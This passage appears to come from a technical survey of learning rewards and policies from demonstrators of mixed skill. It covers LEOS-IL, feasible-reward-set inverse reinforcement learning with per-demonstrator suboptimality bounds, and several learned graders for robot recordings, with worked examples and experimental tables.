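It is less clear that a person could answer them. A pair from a simulated robot consists of joint positions, speeds and motor commands at one instant, and someone who can judge walking well might have no opinion about it. Simpler information would also work. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under one further assumption, a learner can estimate proportions like these if it is given only which of two data sets has the larger share of positive cases. For Ann and Ben, it would be enough to know that Ann is the better demonstrator, which is the kind of comparison da Silva's evaluator made, but between people instead of policies.

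### Anchor points

The further assumption concerns a different ambiguity, which the expert's answers do not remove. The learner could assign Ann a skill of 1, meaning she is perfect, and Ben a skill of 0, meaning he is always wrong. The formula then makes P(Ann) equal to the score, so scores from 0.2 to 0.8 give the same predictions as scores from 0 to 1 did with skills of 0.8 and 0.2. The learner would still rank Ann above Ben, but it would greatly overestimate her skill.

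Pan and colleagues choose between these explanations by assuming that the data contain anchor points, some pairs that almost certainly came from the optimal policy and others that almost certainly came from the suboptimal one. Some scores must then reach 0 and others 1, which rules out the explanation in which Ann is perfect. *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) describes a closely related condition, in which there is at least one unambiguous positive case and one unambiguous negative case. According to *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016), such a condition amounts to choosing the explanation that makes the two components as different as possible.

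The assumption can fail for ordinary human errors. A careless driver may do everything a good driver does and also tailgate now and then. Tailgating is an anchor for bad driving, but good driving has no anchor, because the careless driver also does everything the good driver does. Step 3 also works best when nearly every pair is clear-cut, since it counts a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

### Using the score as a reward

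After sorting the demonstrations, LEOS-IL trains a policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning. The reward for a pair with score x is −ln(1 − x), which is 0 for a pair that is certainly bad, 0.69 at x = 0.5 and 4.6 at x = 0.99. The score depends on which two policies produced the data, so it isn't an estimate of what the demonstrators wanted, and Pan and colleagues say they don't aim to recover a reward that works elsewhere.

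A policy can also collect a high total by repeating a few highly scored actions instead of performing the whole task. Pan and colleagues prove that maximising the score leads to the optimal policy under a condition that rules this out, but the condition is very restrictive. For example, it fails if all optimal pairs have the same score and another policy visits only those pairs, in different proportions. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

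During this second stage, the program keeps training the scoring network because the learner reaches states that no demonstration covered. It treats the learner's behaviour as suboptimal and regularly reselects the best-scoring demonstrated pairs as examples of optimal behaviour. The suboptimal label becomes misleading as the learner improves, so the program freezes the selection once it has almost stopped changing. Without this freeze, the reward on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130 with demonstrations of widely spread skill, and from 5,932 to 1,018 with demonstrations of low skill.

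### Six demonstrators on four robots

Pan and colleagues created six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each by mixing a fully trained policy with an early version of it. In the general test, their skills were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, so half of all pairs were optimal. In the low-skill test, their skills ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so a tenth of the pairs were optimal. All six demonstrators shared the same suboptimal policy, as the method assumes.

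Because the researchers knew where every pair came from, they could also train GAIL on the optimal pairs alone. The robustness gap is how much worse a method performs when trained on the contaminated data than GAIL does when trained on this clean part. The table gives each gap as a percentage of GAIL's clean-data reward. A negative gap means the method did better than GAIL did on clean data.

| Test | Task | GAIL, all pairs | GAIL, optimal pairs | LEOS-IL, all pairs | Gap, GAIL | Gap, LEOS-IL |
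|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ant | 1,387 | 5,660 | 6,085 | 75% | −7% |
| General | HalfCheetah | 3,036 | 9,278 | 8,751 | 67% | 6% |
| General | Swimmer | 77 | 294 | 305 | 74% | −4% |
| General | Walker2d | 949 | 3,703 | 3,959 | 74% | −7% |
| Low-skill | Ant | 1,440 | 5,542 | 5,932 | 74% | −7% |
| Low-skill | HalfCheetah | 3,163 | 9,194 | 7,335 | 66% | 20% |
| Low-skill | Swimmer | 37 | 244 | 195 | 85% | 20% |
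| Low-skill | Walker2d | 738 | 3,533 | 2,962 | 79% | 16% |

In every case, GAIL lost at least about two thirds of the reward it earned with clean data. Even when half the data was optimal, it scored little better than the suboptimal policy's 1,266 on Ant and below that policy's 4,030 on HalfCheetah. LEOS-IL removed most or all of the loss. Its small advantages over GAIL trained on clean data are less certain, because its scores on Ant ranged from 5,434 to 6,085 across runs with different numbers of expert questions, a range that includes GAIL's 5,660.

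A method can have a gap of zero without having found the best policy. On HalfCheetah, the policy that produced the optimal pairs earned 15,948, and GAIL earned only 58% of that when trained on its clean data.

RIL-Co did badly on the same data, scoring 102 on Ant in the general test and 2 in the low-skill test. This fits the condition E > κ/2. When E is 0.5, the classifier's preference for expert behaviour fades away as the learner improves, and when E is 0.1, it reverses once κ passes 0.2.

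### When the skills are similar

In the general test, the first stage of LEOS-IL sorted the pairs almost perfectly, and its skill estimates were off by less than 0.001 on all four robots. The low-skill test was much harder. The next table shows the share of pairs that the first stage marked as optimal (the true share was 10%) and the precision after each stage, which is the proportion of marked pairs that really were optimal.

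| Task, low-skill test | Marked as optimal, first stage | Precision, first stage | Precision, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20% | 52% | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 14% | 74% | 99.9% |
| Swimmer | 13% | 79% | 88% |
| Walker2d | 23% | 43% | 92% |

The method still ranked the six demonstrators in the right order, but it overestimated the skill of each. On Ant, it estimated the worst demonstrator's skill at 0.148 instead of 0.05 and the best one's at 0.246 instead of 0.15.

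The formula helps explain these errors. For two equally represented people with skills of 0.15 and 0.05, the probability that the better one produced a pair is 47% if the pair is certainly bad, 50% if x is 0.5, and 75% if the pair is certainly optimal. A small error in the classifier's output is therefore enough to push a bad pair over the threshold, but it takes a much larger error to reject a good one. On Ant, the first stage missed only about 2 of the 3,000 optimal pairs and wrongly accepted about 2,900 bad ones.

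The classifier is also more sensitive to the target skill t when skills are low. In the general test on Ant, any t from 0.3 to 0.8 gave an accuracy of about 99.9%. In the low-skill test, the classifier rejected every pair when t was 0.4 or below, yet its accuracy was still 90% because 90% of the pairs were bad. At 0.6, precision fell to 12%.

### Knowing how much of the data is good

Besides the expert's answers, Pan and colleagues give the program the true share of optimal pairs, 50% in the general test and 10% in the low-skill test. The second stage selects this fraction of the pairs as optimal. On Ant, the first stage had marked about 5,900 pairs. Keeping only 3,000 removes nearly half of them, so part of the rise in precision from 52% to 98% probably comes from the program being given the true share.

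The researchers also tried other fractions on Ant:

| True share of optimal pairs | Fraction selected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5,888 |
| 10% | 10% | 5,932 |
| 10% | 15% | 3,663 |
| 10% | 20% | 1,757 |
| 50% | 10% | 5,404 |
| 50% | 30% | 5,809 |
| 50% | 50% | 6,085 |
| 50% | 55% | 4,109 |
| 50% | 70% | 2,383 |

Selecting slightly too much data hurts performance badly, while selecting too little barely affects it. A user who doesn't know the true share might rely on the method's own estimate. In the low-skill test on Ant, the estimated skills averaged 20%, and selecting that fraction gave a reward of 1,757, not much more than GAIL achieved with all the data. A cautious user would select a small fraction, but choosing it requires at least a rough idea of how bad the data could be.

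Other methods for selecting robot data rely on similar knowledge. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) sets the selection budget in one experiment to the actual number of successful trajectories. With GiB, the number of subtasks to remove had to be set in advance.

### Human data with smaller gaps

Recordings of real operators may not leave as much room for improvement. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of selecting demonstrations from a robot data set whose operators varied in skill. After correction for multiple comparisons, no selection did significantly better than training on everything, though the margins of error don't rule out useful gains. In one evaluation, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations of the square task raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they reported different checkpoints and changed the number of test runs and the random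 seed for testing, the same selection lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5%.

The contrast with GAIL's losses of 66% to 85% is partly due to how Pan and colleagues built their data. Their bad pairs came from a policy that earned 10% to 25% of the optimal reward, whereas a clumsy operator often still completes the task. The learning algorithms also differed.

Even correct answers from an expert may lead to selecting the less useful data. *CUPID* (2025) reports that the demonstrations people judge to be better do not always produce the most successful policy. In a box-tucking task, selecting demonstrations by measures of quality made the policy worse, because the higher-quality demonstrations taught it a strategy that failed during testing.

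## Upper bounds on how bad each demonstrator is: Kim and colleagues, 2026

Pan and colleagues' expert had to judge individual actions. Someone who can't do that may still know roughly how good each demonstrator is, as a racing team knows how far its junior drivers are behind its professionals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues (2026) use one quality label per demonstrator, a numerical upper bound on that person's suboptimality. Their theory requires neither a model of how people make mistakes nor an optimal demonstrator.

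### Keeping every reward that fits

Kim and colleagues keep every reward function compatible with the data, rather than looking for the one that fits best. Together these functions form the feasible reward set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, trace this idea to a 2021 paper. In that paper the demonstrator is optimal, and the set contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal.

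In Kim's version, a reward r is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each state-action pair, that sum to 1. The fixed scale is necessary because doubling every reward would also double every loss, so a bound would have no definite meaning. If demonstrator k has the occupancy measure d_k, the value of that behaviour is r · d_k and its suboptimality is

SubOpt(r, d_k) = max r · d − r · d_k,

where the maximum is over the occupancy measures d of all possible policies. If the declared bound is ε_k, the program keeps r only when SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k. It does this for every demonstrator and takes the intersection of the resulting sets.

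Checking a reward this way seems to require solving a planning problem to find the maximum. Linear programming avoids that. A reward belongs to the set exactly when there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a, and

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

Here μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The condition on v(s) ensures that v(s) is at least the best total reward obtainable from s, and the condition on ε_k compares that total with what the demonstrator earned. All the inequalities are linear in r and v, so a standard solver can search the set.

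### Three actions and two demonstrators

Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the true reward is (1, 0, 0). Carla splits her choices evenly between actions 1 and 2, and Dev splits his evenly between actions 1 and 3. Each loses 0.5 on average compared with always choosing action 1, and each has a declared bound of 0.5.

| Candidate reward | Carla's loss | Dev's loss | In the feasible set |
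|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | yes |

Carla's choices alone cannot rule out (0, 1, 0), because she picks action 2 half the time. Dev never picks action 2, so his bound rules that reward out. Together, the two demonstrators exclude both rewards that are positive for only one wrong action, but (0, 0.5, 0.5) remains possible. An agent trained on that reward would never choose action 1.

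If someone declares Carla's bound as 0.4, the program excludes the true reward, under which she loses 0.5, but still keeps (0, 0.5, 0.5). It gives no warning, and the feasible set is never empty, however wrong the bounds are, because nobody loses anything under the flat reward in the last row, so that reward satisfies every bound. The damage is small here because (0.9, 0.1, 0) remains feasible and also favours action 1. It would be much worse if someone declared a bound of zero for Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, since the program would then keep only rewards that make hitting cars an optimal way to drive.

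### What another demonstrator adds

Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set of surviving rewards can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's declared bound is smaller than their largest possible loss under any surviving reward. Dev's bound of 0.5 shrinks the set because he would lose 1 under (0, 1, 0), which is consistent with Carla's data. A third person who chose the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and declared a bound of 0.5 would not shrink it further, because that behaviour is the average of Carla's and Dev's, and its loss under any reward is the average of theirs.

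Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage. If the newcomer spends a share α of the time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and the earlier demonstrators visited n pairs, a bound below α/n is enough. This condition is very hard to meet in a large problem. On a grid of 400 squares, one demonstrator with a fixed route from each square covers about 400 pairs, so the bound would have to be below 0.0025 even if the newcomer spent all the time on new pairs. They attribute the small size of the required bound to the scale of the rewards, which average only 1/2,000 if there are five actions per square.

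The racing team example comes from *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), who assumed that one expert is optimal and asked what weaker experts can add. If the optimal expert chooses action A₁ over A₂, A₁ must be at least as good, but the margin is unknown. If a weaker expert chooses A₂ and is known to lose at most 0.5, the margin cannot exceed 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1, that removes a quarter of the feasible set. The weaker expert is informative only if it behaves differently from the optimal one and the bound is tight. Their theory also covers lower bounds on how much worse an expert is than the best.

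Estimating the set with this extra information is never easier than with the optimal expert alone, and Poiani and colleagues show that it can require many more samples when a weaker expert rarely takes some actions.

### What the recovery guarantees cover

Without an optimal expert, the aim is to recover the rewards under which the unseen optimal policy, with occupancy measure d\*, would be optimal. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the gap, the largest value of SubOpt(r, d\*) over all surviving rewards. They prove two upper limits on this gap, both assuming that every declared bound is true.

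One limit depends on closeness to the optimal policy. Take any weighted average d of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and let ε be the same average of their bounds. Then

gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε,

where ‖d − d\*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The reason is that the averaged behaviour loses at most ε under any surviving reward, and no reward exceeds 1, so switching to d\* changes the value by at most the distance. For a person who picks action 1 95% of the time and action 2 otherwise, with a bound of 0.05, the limit is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. For Carla and Dev it is 1.5, which is useless because a gap can't exceed 1. Their actual gap is 2/3, from the reward (0, 2/3, 1/3). Averaging cannot cancel their mistakes, since nobody takes a wrong action a negative number of times.

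The other limit requires no near-optimal demonstrator. Call a reward wrong if the optimal policy loses more than δ under it. For each wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′, under which the optimal policy is optimal, that meet two conditions. First, k's loss under r′ must be within δ of the declared bound. Second, moving from r′ to the wrong reward must raise the optimal policy's value by more than it raises k's. Demonstrator k's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds the bound, which excludes that reward. If this works for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

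This condition is stricter than "sufficient coverage", as Kim and colleagues describe it. Under r′ the optimal policy does at least as well as k, so under the wrong reward it must do strictly better than k. That is impossible if the wrong reward is positive only at a state-action pair the optimal policy never visits and zero everywhere else, because the optimal policy's return is then zero. As a result, δ can't be smaller than the largest share of discounted time that any policy could spend on such a state-action pair. In the three-action example that share is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Carla and Dev still exclude (0, 1, 0), so the method can work where the theorem does not apply.

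A small gap also doesn't ensure that the learned reward is useful. The flat reward contributes nothing to the gap. Under (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), the optimal policy loses only 0.05, yet an agent trained on that reward would never take action 1.

### Choosing one reward from the set

To train an agent, someone has to pick a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximises

r · (d̄ − d_base),

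where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and d_base is that of a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse than they are. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest choosing actions uniformly at random. With Carla, Dev and a uniform baseline, the rule selects the true reward. With Carla's bound wrongly set at 0.4, it selects (0.9, 0.1, 0), which leads to the same behaviour.

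They also describe two kinds of extra constraint that rule out the flat reward. The first kind, comparisons between demonstrators, gives linear constraints much like da Silva's. The second, a coverage penalty, makes state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited worse than the best available choice by a set margin. This removes many arbitrary rewards, but it would also penalize a good action that no demonstrator had tried.

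### Data on which likelihood and ranking fail

Kim and colleagues construct data on which the error of maximum-entropy IRL and ranking methods stays large, even when the upper bound on their own method's gap is made arbitrarily small.

The maximum-entropy example has two actions, and only action 1 earns any reward. Suppose one demonstrator picks action 1 90% of the time and has a bound of 0.1, while three others always pick action 2 and have a bound of 1. With every inverse temperature set to 1, the reward (0, 1) has the highest likelihood, although it is the reverse of the true reward. The feasible set excludes (0, 1) because, under the good demonstrator's bound, the reward for action 2 can exceed the reward for action 1 by at most 0.11.

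The baseline in the proof may use the declared bounds to give bad demonstrators a lower inverse temperature, but it has to fix these values before fitting the reward. Unless the bad demonstrators' inverse temperatures are exactly zero, enough of them will still outweigh the good one. If each bad demonstrator has an inverse temperature of 0.01 and the good one has 1, 143 bad demonstrators are enough to put action 2 ahead by 0.9. The proposition does not cover Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, because it estimates the inverse temperatures and receives no bounds. Estimating inverse temperatures alone would not help in this example, though, because the likelihood is highest when the three bad demonstrators are treated as perfectly reliable and the good one as random.

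The advantage of the feasible set is smaller than the proposition suggests. With a uniform baseline, Kim's selection rule picks a reward of about (0.44, 0.56), because the average demonstrator mostly chooses action 2. This reward gives the optimal policy a loss of only 0.11, but an agent trained on it would always choose action 2, as it would under the maximum-entropy reward. A baseline that always picks action 2 would lead to the correct reward. The data also include a demonstrator known to be nearly optimal, so a user could learn from that demonstrator alone.

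The ranking example has three actions, and again only action 1 is good. One demonstrator always takes it, two middling ones nearly always take action 2, and a bad one always takes action 3. The estimator uses the same loss as T-REX and D-REX. It receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Two of the three favour action 2, and the fitted reward is (0, 1, 0).

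The construction leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the middling ones. If the middling demonstrators take action 1 in 5% of cases, adding those two comparisons changes the fitted reward to (1, 0, 0), so a complete ranking would have solved this problem. Both examples prove that failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens with real data.

### Twenty portals and twenty demonstrators

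The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which moves a robot from its entrance to another square. The robot enters a portal with a separate action, IN, which has no effect elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated demonstrators who took the best route they could using the portals they knew. In one test, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. In the other, mentioned earlier in connection with IRLEED, each demonstrator knew one different portal, so adding demonstrators covered more portals without improving the quality of the demonstrations.

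Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The baseline was maximum-entropy IRL with every inverse temperature fixed at 1. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Test | Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing knowledge | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
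| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The result where each demonstrator knew one portal is more impressive, because none of them knew more than a twentieth of the shortcuts. Each demonstrator's bound has to hold separately, so the 19 who walk past a portal do not outweigh the one who uses it, whereas in maximum-entropy IRL they would.

Kim and colleagues' coverage theorem cannot guarantee an error as small as the 0.043 measured here, although they say it predicts this result. A robot could walk to a square near the middle, where there is no portal, and keep choosing IN. It would then spend about 61% of its discounted time on a state-action pair that the optimal policy never visits, so δ could not be below 0.61.

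The comparison has other weaknesses. The measure is the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, not the true performance of a robot trained on that reward, and the two can differ, as in the examples above. Kim and colleagues left out ranking methods because those methods did worse and need an ordering that the setting does not assume. But an ordering is available when knowledge increases from one demonstrator to the next.

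They also set every bound to 0.1, for the demonstrator who knew all the portals as well as for those who knew one, so the bounds contained no information about who was better. The experiment tests the effect of constraining each demonstrator separately, together with the selection rule, but not the value of knowing people's skill.

### Scoring a language model's tool calls

Estimating a feasible set exactly is impractical in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable algorithm must observe the expert in every state, even if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert's suboptimality lies in a known range. In their proof, an expert who takes the same action everywhere has a different feasible set from one who deviates in a single state, so the algorithm can't skip any state.

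Lazzati and colleagues instead grade a proposed reward by how far the expert's behavior falls short of optimal under it. For example, if an expert eats a muffin, a reward of 0.99 for muffins and 1 for cake is almost compatible with that choice, while a reward of 0 for muffins and 1 for cake is not. The traditional feasible set excludes both. Their algorithm checks one reward at a time, and the number of environment samples it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

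For a more practical method, Kim and colleagues train a neural network with penalties in place of the constraints. The program checks the condition on v(s) only at recorded state-action pairs, so the guarantees no longer strictly apply. A variant learns each action's advantage (how much worse the action is than the best one) instead of separate reward and value functions.

Kim and colleagues tested this variant on arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of every other tool's name. They used 2,000 questions to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers. On another 200 questions, they counted how often the model scored the correct answer higher than the same answer with one wrong tool name.

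Over ten runs, this win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected from an uninformative score. With five demonstrators, four write "unknown" wherever the fifth writes the correct tool, so a method that rewards common behaviour learns the error.

The feasible-set method also had information that the maximum-entropy baseline lacked. Its selection rule compared the demonstrators with a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown", the same mistake that the demonstrators made. In effect, this gave the method a labelled example of failure for every question. The pretrained model before fine-tuning, which Kim and colleagues suggest as a baseline for language models, would probably make more varied mistakes. They did not train a second model on the scores, because this would have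 made the comparison harder to interpret. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can distinguish a correct answer from a nearly correct one, but not that they can be used to train a model to use the tools.

### Where the bounds would come from

Every bound in this experiment was again 0.1, although each demonstrator could use only one tool in five. Poiani and colleagues used a separate bound for each expert in a small forest-management simulation, but they calculated the bounds from the true reward, which nobody has in a real IRL problem.

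Poiani and colleagues also derive bounds that don't require the reward. If a person pursues the right reward but discounts the future by γ′ instead of γ, the loss in total reward is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ at 0.95 and γ′ at 0.94, the bound is a third of the largest total anyone could earn. With γ′ at 0.90, it equals that total and so excludes nothing. A similar formula covers people who learned the task under different conditions, such as on another machine. With γ still at 0.95, it becomes useless once the chance that an action leads to a given outcome differs between the two conditions by about 1.3 percentage points. A third formula remains useful for larger differences. Someone who departs from the optimal policy 5% of the time in every state loses at most a tenth of the largest total. However, applying this formula requires knowing the optimal policy, which Kim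 and colleagues' setting rules out.

Relative bounds may be easier for people to give. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) considers a demonstration whose cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best safe one, and infers that any alternative with a low enough cost must be unsafe. If a demonstrated route has a cost of 12 and δ is 0.2, only routes with a cost below 10 are certain to be unsafe. With a larger δ, the learner can rule out fewer routes. This approach requires a known cost function, so it is better suited to learning where a robot may not go than to learning what people want.

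Statistical methods could also estimate a bound. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) bounds how much a policy loses when the reward is unknown, and tests the bound on a range of policies using nine optimal demonstrations. This could help rate weaker demonstrators once good demonstrations exist, but it does not provide a starting point when every demonstrator is flawed.

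If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring the penalties and the performance on validation data. The penalties are a poor sign of whether the bounds have become too tight, because a nearly flat reward can satisfy every bound. Validation performance is more informative, but someone has to judge it, which adds another quality label.

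## Models trained to grade demonstrations, and what the grades cost

A method that uses quality labels may need only a few. Da Silva's evaluator answered between 3 and 28 questions, and Pan and colleagues' expert sometimes answered only one. The time per label varies more. Marking a recording as a success takes about as long as watching it, a comparison means watching two recordings, and scoring progress throughout a recording takes many decisions. Anyone can see that a robot has dropped a cup, but some labels require expertise that few people have, such as a rating of how far a racing driver falls short of the best.

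A program can grade behaviour in place of a person once somebody has built a success detector or a reward function. This is often easy in simulation, because the simulator tracks the position of every object. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), researchers working with real robots usually label episodes by hand or tune a brittle hand-written reward through extensive trial and error. Judging new behaviour also requires running the robot. In the paper's experiments, a robot arm practised each of two tasks for 6,000 steps, in episodes of at most 70 steps, so a person grading every episode had to make at least 86 judgements per task.

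The same experiments give a rough idea of how much wrong labels hurt. With a person's grades, the arm's success rate rose from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. It reached 50% and 80% with grades from the researchers' own model, but only 10% and 45% with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a less accurate grader. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smaller gaps could be chance. In simulation, however, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a grader's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on its grades.

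### Making failures out of successes

The grader in these experiments, RoboReward, is a vision-language model. Given an instruction and a video of a robot, it produces a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most public robot recordings show successes, which teach a grader little about failure, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short to make partial successes. Together with real failures that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples.

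On a test set with new task descriptions and labels that people had checked one by one, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

Cutting a successful demonstration short doesn't add a collision or a dropped object, so Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, caused accidents in simulation. They switched off collision avoidance, moved the point where the gripper closed, or twisted the arm while it carried something. A program then scored progress at every moment, and the score rose until the accident and fell afterwards. Sometimes the gripper grasped the object despite the shift, so the program also discarded episodes in which the intended failure had not happened. With recordings from other sources, the data set contained 26,579 episodes.

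DenseReward's average error on its own test data was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 when it was trained without examples of failure. On DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings, its error was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give if true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even so, adding DenseReward's scores to reinforcement learning on a real arm raised success from six to eight out of ten trials at stacking cups, and from four to seven out of ten at putting a ball in a basket.

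### Robometer: comparing whole recordings

A failed attempt has no obvious progress score, but it is clearly worse than a success at the same task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used this to train a grader on far more varied data. Their collection, released in March 2026, contains about 1.06 million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people. Each training example consists of an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal lengths prevent the model from using duration as a clue to quality. The model learns three things at once:

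1. **Progress.** In a successful video, frame t out of T has a progress label of t/T.
2. **Success.** The label is 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards.
3. **Comparison.** The model predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

Robometer is trained on three kinds of comparison. The first pairs a success with a failure. The second pairs videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The third pairs a successful video with a copy that runs partly backwards, so the copy shows progress being undone. T-REX scored each trajectory separately and then compared the totals, whereas Robometer processes both videos together. When Liang and colleagues switched Robometer to separate scoring, the rank correlation between its final scores and the true quality of the recordings fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

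On new recordings from three universities, in unfamiliar scenes and partly with unfamiliar robots, that correlation was 0.50 and 0.47 for RoboReward's two models. A version of Robometer that learned only progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed recordings as well raised it to 0.64. Robometer picked the better of two recordings of different quality 82.5% of the time. Its 17.5% error rate could be harmless or damaging, because T-REX's tolerance for wrong pairs varied widely between tasks.

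A user can apply the finished model to a new recording without training it further. It gives a progress score and a probability of success for every frame and, if there are two recordings, a preference between them. Liang and colleagues used these outputs in several ways:

- **Practice on a real robot.** The progress scores served as the reward, and the success prediction ended each episode. After about 40 minutes, success at moving a bowl had risen from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward.
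- **Learning from mixed recordings.** The scores served as rewards for a fixed set of expert and clumsy demonstrations. The resulting policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward.
- **Selecting demonstrations.** Robometer picked the 100 most suitable segments from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. Policies fine-tuned on them succeeded 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative selection.

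### RoboFailAtlas: labelling what went wrong

*RoboFailAtlas* followed later in 2026 with 124,354 recordings of a pretrained policy attempting 85 simulated tasks. The policy failed in 69% of the recordings. Detailed annotations cover 29,500 recordings from 50 tasks. They mark when something went wrong, which of 36 failure types occurred, which of 15 kinds of task condition remained unmet, and whether the robot recovered.

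Progress in these annotations depends on completed steps instead of elapsed time. Each task has several phases, and the score is the average share of steps completed in each phase. Handing a block from one arm to the other has four phases, the third of which has two steps. A robot that has finished the first two phases and one step of the third scores

(1 + 1 + ½ + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

If it then drops the block, the lost steps no longer count and the score falls.

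The annotated recordings contain almost 465,000 scored moments. A person would need about 1,300 hours to score them, assuming ten seconds each. Instead, a Gemini model drafted the annotations, programs checked them, and people corrected the cases the checks flagged. On a sample, Gemini's failure labels agreed with the final human labels 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between people. The success labels came directly from the simulator.

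The grader learns to predict progress, success and the failure labels. After each short sequence of actions, it gives the robot the reward

rise in progress + predicted success − failure penalties,

where the success term applies only at the end of an episode. The penalties are small. They can lower an episode's total by at most 0.15, while a flawless success earns about 2.

The researchers used several rewards to improve the same starting policy on five tasks:

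| Reward during practice | Average success after practice |
|---|---|
| No further practice | 38.0% |
| Predicted success only | 38.6% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| The simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Predicted progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

The model that predicted only success best distinguished successes from failures, yet its reward barely improved the policy. Even the simulator's error-free signal helped only slightly. A success signal at the end doesn't identify which action caused a failure, while the penalties give some of this information earlier. With 500 test scenes per reward, the ten-point advantage is unlikely to come from the choice of scenes, but the experiment used only one random seed for training. The grader that supplied the penalties had also been trained on failure labels, so the penalties aren't the only difference.

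The failure labels can also guide the choice of demonstrations. The researchers found the actions at which the policy was weakest and selected the matching parts of successful expert recordings. Training on these parts raised average success to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% for a random selection of the same size, although one of the five tasks did 7 points worse. All the recordings in this test were good, so the labels were used to find useful demonstrations, not to separate good ones from bad.

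### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

Each research group's grader did best on that group's own test. The next table shows average progress errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The second row shows rank correlations instead.

| Test | RoboReward (larger model) | Robometer | DenseReward | RoboFailAtlas grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseReward's test data | 0.230 | 0.366 | 0.081 | – |
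| Robometer's new recordings (rank correlation) | 0.47 | 0.64 | – | – |
| RoboFailAtlas's test data | 0.256 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.096 |

Part of this pattern comes from different definitions of progress. Robometer learned to equate progress with elapsed time, so its scores will differ from a count of completed steps even when they are sensible. Separating successes from failures depends less on definitions, but the other graders did poorly at that too. When a random success is paired with a random failure from RoboFailAtlas, Robometer's final progress score is higher for the success 75% of the time, compared with 64% for DenseReward's and 52% for RoboReward's. Guessing would give 50%. This test did not use Robometer's separate success prediction, which might have done better.

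RoboFailAtlas's own grader had the advantage of training on the same 50 tasks it was tested on. The best evidence of how it handles new tasks comes from a version trained on only ten of the 50, which had an error of 0.120 on those ten and 0.176 over all 50. If every task counts equally, its error on the 40 unfamiliar tasks was about 0.19, roughly twice the full grader's 0.096 over all 50.

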